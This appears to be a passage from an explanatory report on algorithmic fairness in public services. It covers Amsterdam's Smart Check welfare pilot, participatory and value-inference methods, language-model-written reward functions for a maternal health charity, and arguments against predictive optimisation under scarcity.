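The city also had earlier evidence of the method's limits. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the city in October 2020. She compared several fairness methods and found that they did not always work as promised. How much they reduced predictive power depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

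### The live pilot

The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive traits and chose applications better than staff did. The pilot then ran for about three months in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had flagged. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

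The surplus of investigations is the easier result to explain. In the training data at least half of the cases were investigation-worthy, but among ordinary applicants the share was surely much lower. Suppose it was 7%, the share that caseworkers used to flag, and that the share in the training data was exactly half. If nothing else differed, the real odds for an applicant at the cut-off would be:

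(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

That is a chance of about 9%, so roughly nine in ten people just above the cut-off would have done nothing to deserve an investigation. To select only people who were more likely than not to need one, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.93. Lighthouse Reports agrees that the cut-off was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

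A higher cut-off would not explain why the bias reversed. Perhaps the new applicants differed from those in the first test, so a correction that suited the first applicants went too far for the new ones. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. A gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. If both error rates were twice as high, a 22% gap would appear by chance about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size could therefore detect signs of bias more easily than it could measure how large the bias was.

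It is also unclear how well the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection process. If it did, the city could compare the model's results only with earlier ones, when the applicants may have been different.

The project team wanted to continue testing for perhaps another 12 months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city roughly estimated that it had spent 500,000 euros on Smart Check, plus 35,000 euros on Deloitte's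 work.

### The case for a better model

People who worked on Smart Check did not think its failure discredited the idea. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why algorithms should have to meet a higher standard than people, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. In October 2023, weeks before the city stopped the project, its executive made a similar argument in the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office. The executive rejected a ban on algorithms, argued that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions, and promised that high-risk algorithms would in future need its own approval.

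The most obvious improvement would be better labels. If the city investigated a random sample of applicants, as the IRS does with taxpayers, it would learn about people whom nobody had suspected. It could also replace "investigation-worthy" with a label less open to interpretation, such as how much the city would have overpaid on an application. Small errors on a form would no longer count the same as hidden savings.

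Both remedies have drawbacks. If 7% of applications contain a problem, 1,000 random investigations would produce only 70 useful cases and intrude on 930 people who had done nothing wrong. Staff would still decide what counted as an error, so they would need common rules and perhaps a second opinion from someone who did not know the applicant's background.

### The case against suspicion

The Participation Council argued in its letter that running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent. This objection does not depend on the quality of the data. The city also appealed to proportionality, arguing that a model that selected applications accurately would spare innocent people an investigation. The city was comparing Smart Check with the existing checks, while the council was asking whether such a small problem justified treating every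 applicant as a possible suspect.

Anke van der Vliet, a council member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalls that members wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. She and other advocates thought the city should deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the requirement to document every change in a person's life, and officials' distrust. Hearing that caseworkers were biased did not persuade her to support the algorithm, because the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory.

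De Zwart suggested an algorithm that would look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It could use many of the same techniques as Smart Check, but its mistakes would do much less harm. People it wrongly flagged would receive an offer of help they did not need, while those Smart Check wrongly flagged might have to hand over bank statements. People it missed would still go without welfare, as they do now.

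The city cannot stop checking, because national law sets the conditions for welfare and obliges municipalities to penalise people who break them. The law treats any failure to report required information as fraud, even an honest mistake. But the city has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter from the City of Amsterdam to the council, Groot Wassink wrote that social security had come to rely too much on distrust and control. The city now wanted to treat an application as a request for help, lower its fines and distinguish more clearly between mistakes and deliberate abuse.

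In the city's surveys, between 81% and 93% of the applicants who answered gave good marks for friendliness, respect and trust in the city. But those whose applications had failed gave much lower marks, and they are the ones most likely to have been strongly affected by the checks.

The pilot is good evidence that this model, with this label and cut-off, should not have continued. It doesn't show whether a model trained on random investigations would also have failed, because nobody built one. It is even less useful for judging the council's objection, since a perfectly accurate and unbiased Smart Check would still have scored every applicant for suspicion. Nor does a badly made model prove that a city is wrong to look for errors. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher who helped with the city's handbook, says that whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all is a difficult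 question. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in the university magazine Cursor, she suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

Bodaar says the city will not use AI to assess welfare applications again. But Groot Wassink's letter announced a trial that would add random checks to those staff make when they are suspicious, to find out whether bias affects whom they investigate. Random checks could also show how many errors there are among people nobody suspects. Neither the developers nor the Participation Council had that figure when they made their arguments.

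## Writing the missing values into the objective, and the argument for not optimising

Amsterdam's officials decided for themselves which kind of equal treatment Smart Check should aim for. Researchers have looked to three other sources for the missing values: the judgements of the people affected, records of past decisions, and priorities written in ordinary language. All three can make the objective function more complete, but none gives people a reason for a decision or a right to appeal. Some scholars argue that certain decisions should not rest on predictions about individuals at all, however good the objective.

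### Asking the people affected

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Somebody has to choose a recipient for each donation. The nearest one saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people. *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 paper by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff built an algorithm to make this choice.

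Participants answered a series of questions, each of which described a donation and two possible recipients. The descriptions included the travel time, the poverty rate in the area and how long ago the organisation had last received food. The participant chose one of the two. From these answers, a program estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact:

score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + …

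Pr(choose A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

The function Φ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, which is one half when the scores are equal. The program searches for the weights, β, that make the person's answers most likely.

Suppose Rosa prefers a pantry 20 minutes away, where 30% of people are poor, to one 10 minutes away, where 20% are. For her, ten percentage points of poverty outweigh ten extra minutes of driving. If she changes her mind when the poorer area is 40 minutes away, ten points matter less to her than 30 extra minutes. Further questions narrow down how many extra minutes she would accept for ten points. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the model trained on their answers, and choose the one that represented them better.

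For each donation, every participant's model then ranked the possible recipients, and the program combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives more points for a higher place. Suppose there are three recipients, so that first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Three models rank a church pantry first, a school second and a shelter third. Two models rank the school first, the shelter second and the pantry third. The school wins with seven points, ahead of the pantry with six and the shelter with two, although most models ranked the pantry first. The method therefore tends to favour recipients that most people find acceptable.

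The participants also said how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave a little under half the weight to the charity's staff and the least to donors. When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making journeys longer. Participants generally felt that their models represented them, and building the models revealed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions.

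This comes closer to consent than anything a developer can do alone, but it depends on people having stable views to report. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that studies of kidney allocation, which combined people's preferences in a similar way, found individual responses diverse and unstable. If Rosa would answer differently next week, her model represents only how she felt on the afternoon she answered. The researchers also chose which facts appeared in the questions, so a volunteer who knew that one pantry treated its visitors badly could not express this by choosing between travel times and poverty rates.

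*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm closer to local values, but warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

### Working out values from past choices

An institution's past decisions also contain information about what it values, but its ranking of households is hard to interpret on its own. A programme may put one household ahead of another because that household would gain more from the money, or because the programme values helping that household more. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separates these two explanations. An earlier version circulated in 2022 as *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*.

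Suppose a programme pays Ana before Bea, and a transfer would raise Ana's spending by 20 pesos and Bea's by 10. Ana would come first even if the programme valued both women equally, so the ranking is not evidence that it favours Ana. If the transfer would instead raise Ana's spending by 10 pesos and Bea's by 20, paying Ana first would make sense only if the programme valued a peso for her more than twice as much as a peso for Bea.

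The researchers applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about 20 dollars a month. They represented the value of paying household i as:

valueᵢ = wᵢ × (b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + b₃Δ₃ᵢ + a)

The three Δs are the predicted effects of the payment on the household's spending, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days. The bs are the values the policy places on those effects, and a is the value of making the payment regardless of them. The welfare weight, wᵢ, is the priority the policy gives to that kind of household.

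The researchers first estimated how much different households gained from PROGRESA by comparing 320 randomly chosen villages where it started in 1998 with another 186 where it started in 2000. They then looked for the values of w, b and a that best explained how the programme had ranked 7,767 households. They also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about whom such a programme should favour.

The table shows the results on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no preference and a negative number means lower priority.

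| Characteristic | Place in the 1999 ranking | Welfare weight implied in 1999 | Welfare weight implied by a 2003 revision | Residents' stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Higher income | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each additional member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head completed middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

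Indigenous households ranked far above similar non-indigenous households, but they also gained much more from the money. After allowing for this, the researchers found that the ranking implied a slightly lower weight on indigenous households than on others. The residents wanted to give indigenous households slightly more weight, and the revised formula of 2003 came close to that.

VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) reports that residents' values were by and large similar to the programme's. Both mostly weighted household characteristics in the same direction, but by different amounts. The 1999 formula counted education against a household about eleven times as strongly as residents did. The survey's estimate for income was also too uncertain to rule out that residents had no preference for poorer households, at least among the poor.

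The method can also work in reverse, deriving a policy from a set of values. A programme designed only to improve schooling would have put richer and smaller households first, and reduced missed school days from 0.169 to 0.146 per child each month. One based on the residents' preferences would have given indigenous households much higher priority. It would also have done slightly better than the real programme on all three outcomes, with average spending about 1.4% higher.

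To separate benefit from priority, the researchers needed a characteristic that affects how much a household gains but not how much priority the policy gives it. They used characteristics such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household. If officials did care about these characteristics, the method would wrongly count part of that concern as an interest in the programme's effects. Without a characteristic that affects only the gain, a preference for certain households could explain every ranking, and we could learn nothing from the effects.

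The implied values may also differ from what officials intended. PROGRESA's formula was a proxy means test, and its designers did not yet know who would gain most. The formula could therefore give indigenous households less weight without anyone deciding that it should. Björkegren and colleagues present the method mainly as an audit, which lets officials or campaigners compare a policy's implied values with the values they want. An agency that copied the implied values into a new objective function would preserve its old mistakes. The ranking also contains no information about how the programme treated people, such as whether it explained a refusal.

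### Putting priorities into words

Health workers and officials rarely think in welfare weights, but they can say whom they want to help. Researchers working with ARMMAN, an Indian charity, have used language models to turn such statements into objective functions.

ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% drop out within three months, and health workers can telephone only a small number of women each week to encourage them. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that has chosen which women they call since April 2022. SAHELI's objective gives one point for each week in which a woman listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.

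For each woman, SAHELI estimates the chance that she will listen next week with and without a call, depending on whether she listened this week. It uses these chances to calculate the long-term gain from calling her now, then selects the women with the highest gains. Women who would keep listening anyway get low priority, as do women who would not listen even after a call. The objective counts a week of listening equally for every woman. A charity that wants to reach the poorest women first has to change the formula, which takes time and technical skill.

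Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, tried to automate this work:

1. A person writes a priority, such as favouring older women.
2. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, writes several possible reward functions in computer code. A reward function sets how many points the system earns for each woman who listens.
3. A simulation shows which groups of women would benefit under each function.
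4. The language model picks the function whose results best fit the instruction, and uses it as a starting point for another attempt.

The researchers tested 16 instructions on simulated women, based on anonymous records of 7,668 mothers. They scored each result on a scale where 0 meant calling women at random and 1 meant using a reward function a person wrote for that instruction. The existing objective scored 0.57 on average. The language model scored 0.87 on its first attempt and 0.93 after revising its work.

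However, the human-written function is only one way to interpret each instruction. The one written for older women counted a week of listening by a woman in the oldest group 21 times as much as a week by anybody else. An example of the language model's revised function counted it 1.2 times as much. Newer language models may interpret instructions better, but the instruction to "favour older women" does not include a weight.

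Some instructions were also unclear about which women they meant. For an instruction about women who had difficulty with technology, the human-written function favoured those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. One of the language model's functions favoured only those who used a husband's phone and had also registered through certain organisations. The researchers expect health experts to check the simulated results before anyone uses such a function. This is sensible because an expert can see from the results who would receive fewer calls, without reading the code.

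### When two priorities conflict

A health worker may want to favour both older women and women with low incomes, but calls are limited, so favouring one group can mean fewer calls for the other. The 2024 method let the language model settle such conflicts, and it sometimes chose a function that helped one group greatly and harmed the other. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) instead has the language model propose 20 reward functions, and a separate program scores each one on each priority. A rule chosen by the user then combines the scores to choose a function.

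Suppose three functions would increase listening in the two groups as follows:

| Function | Older women | Women with low incomes | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | **22** | 40 | 2 |
| B | 15% | 6% | 21 | **90** | 6 |
| C | 8% | 8% | 16 | 64 | **8** |

A user who wants the largest total gain chooses A. One who wants neither group to fall far behind chooses C, and one who wants the largest product of the two groups' gains chooses B, a compromise. The user still has to make a moral choice, but can now see and explain it.

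The method can also protect groups that the instruction does not mention. In one simulation, favouring women with low incomes reduced the benefit to highly educated women, which the user might not have expected. The researchers tried two ways of preventing such shifts. When they asked the language model to avoid them, the shifts fell by less than a tenth and the favoured groups no longer gained. Scoring the shifts separately, as another priority, was much more effective. It reduced them by about two-thirds, and the favoured groups gained slightly more than before.

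Charities often cannot send private health data to a commercial language model, so Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trained a small model that a charity could run itself. They used 9,500 comparisons between reward functions. Another language model made these comparisons, so the training data did not include the judgements of mothers or health workers. When measured by human-written reward functions, the small model's best score with unaltered training data was 5,797. Standard training scored 5,465, and the 2024 method with a larger model scored 6,073. When asked to favour both young and elderly women, the version with standard training also gave extra points for little education and low income. The improved version dropped income but kept education.

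All of these results come from simulations, as do those of *VORTEX* (2025), which used 800 imaginary mothers. *Balancing Act* used partly invented effects for the calls, because the real records contained too few calls to estimate the effects well. ARMMAN's field trials tested the original objective, which counts only listening. They are good evidence that an algorithm can choose whom to call, but they do not show that an algorithm following a health worker's written priorities would reach the right women.

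### The argument against predictive optimisation

These methods assume that a better objective would make the algorithm acceptable. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues doubt this for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight important systems in detail, including COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Their argument doesn't cover Boston's bus program, which made no forecasts about individuals.

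The developers of such systems claim that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues make seven objections to these claims and find that all seven apply to each of the eight systems. A better objective would answer some of them more fully than others:

| Objection | How far a better objective would help |
|---|---|
| An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision | A great deal, if it measures the effect of the decision |
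| The recorded outcome is not what the institution cares about | Partly, if a better record exists |
| The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge | Very little |
| Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method | Not at all |
| The system works less well for some groups | Partly, but faulty records remain faulty |
| People cannot properly contest the decision | Not at all |
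| People change their behaviour in response to the system | Partly, if it covers what they would otherwise neglect |

ARMMAN's trials show how much can be done about the first objection. The researchers originally trained SAHELI to predict women's listening as accurately as possible, and later trained it directly on how much listening its choices would produce. In a trial with three groups of 3,000 women, both versions made the same number of calls, but the original reduced the loss of listeners by 10% compared with making no calls, and the new version by 31%.

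The charity also took seriously the second objection, that listening to a message is only a proxy for better health. A later study of 34,453 women compared the use of iron and calcium supplements after birth, and *Decisions and Deployment* reports significant improvements in health behaviour. Few public bodies that use predictive systems have checked their proxies this way.

The objection about prediction is harder to answer because much of what happens to people depends on events after the decision, such as a parent losing a job or a defendant finding one. More data and better models can reduce the error, but changing what the system maximises does not make these events easier to predict. Where predictions are poor, an objective that includes more values only combines several poor predictions.

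Contesting a decision is harder still. An applicant who is refused a benefit because the agency's records show the wrong income can produce a payslip. But if the agency refuses because people with similar records often fail to complete a programme, the applicant has no evidence to produce, since the programme has not yet started. A proper appeal would need an official who could set the prediction aside, and Wang and colleagues point out that such appeals use up the time and money that automation was supposed to save. The liver patient could not appeal against her score, and she still could not have done so if it had counted every year of her life.

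Wang and colleagues conclude that redesigning a system does not easily remove these objections, and that developers should have to show that their systems are not harmful. Their argument is most convincing for systems that punish or exclude people. A wrong forecast from COMPAS may keep somebody in jail, while a wrong forecast from SAHELI may lead to an unnecessary phone call. But SAHELI's mistakes can also deprive another woman of a call she needed, so a system that only offers help can still do harm when there isn't enough help for everyone.

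### When there is too little for everyone

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines the effects of scarcity even when every prediction is correct. It compares two ways of using a priority list. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. Under weighted shares, each category receives a fixed proportion of the places.

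Suppose 200 people urgently need housing, 800 need it less urgently, and there are 100 places.

| Rule | Chance for an urgent case | Chance for a less urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 50% | 0% |
| Shares of 70% and 30% | 35% | 3.75% |

Strict ranking leaves the larger group with no chance of a place. Weighted shares give everyone some chance, but 30 places go to people with less urgent needs while urgent cases go without. Better predictions would not settle which rule is fairer.

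The choice can also affect groups that neither rule mentions. Moon and Guha used the numbers of families and single adults in a large North American city's homeless shelters and supposed that families came first. Refugees were more likely than other people to be in families. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others. An official might consider that gap of about one percentage point small, but it means refugees had a 26% better chance, which a person waiting for a home might notice. Weighted shares of 70% for families and 30% for single adults would reduce that advantage to 13%.

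The paper argues that such relative gaps can become "explosive" under strict ranking as resources run out, but this is true only in some cases. As long as there are too few places even for the top category, halving the number of places halves both groups' chances, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio becomes extreme when one group has hardly any members in the top category. An agency can check this before adopting a ranking by counting how many members of each group are in each category.

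Moon and Guha argue more broadly that governments should not treat efficient ranking as a substitute for resources. The choice of objective function can affect who gets the 100 places, but it cannot increase the number of places.

### What people and simple rules leave out

The usual reply to these criticisms is that the alternatives also neglect important values. Officials can be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were, or inconsistent, as the food charity's staff discovered when they tried to state their priorities. The simulations of New York bail decisions suggested that judges could have jailed fewer people without increasing crime. Replacing an algorithm with human discretion may therefore only make the omissions harder to find, because officials do not write down a formula that outsiders can test.

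Simple rules are easier to inspect, but they can waste scarce help. In ARMMAN's first trial, which lasted seven weeks and involved 23,003 women, one group received calls in rotation, a rule that requires no predictions. The rotation reduced the loss of listeners by about 5% compared with making no calls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The algorithm reduced it by 32%. The direct comparison between the two was less certain (p = 0.098), but it also favoured the algorithm. The rotation treated the women equally, but it probably left many of them without the information the programme was meant to provide.

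Moon and Guha accept that lotteries and first-come-first-served queues may be fairer as procedures, but note that an agency may be unable to defend them when some people's needs are much more urgent than others'. A queue also favours people who hear about a service early and have time to apply.

This reply weakens the objections about measurement, prediction and bias, which apply to officials as well as to software. It does less to answer the objection about appeals. A caseworker can consider a fact that isn't in any database, change the decision and explain why, provided the agency allows it. A lottery can't take such facts into account either, but its result isn't a judgment about the person who loses, so that person has less to contest.

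The reply also works only if somebody makes the comparison. Showing that caseworkers are biased does not show that a particular algorithm is better, as Amsterdam found in its pilot. ARMMAN's trial is a better example to follow because it tested the algorithm against both a simple rule and no calls. A public agency could do the same on a small scale, record outcomes that the objective leaves out, and stop if those outcomes get worse. It could also ask people what they want, as preference-based refugee matching does, or let officials choose among several nearly optimal plans, as San Francisco did with its school hours. If the algorithm then does only slightly better than a rule that everyone can understand, the agency has a good reason to keep the rule.
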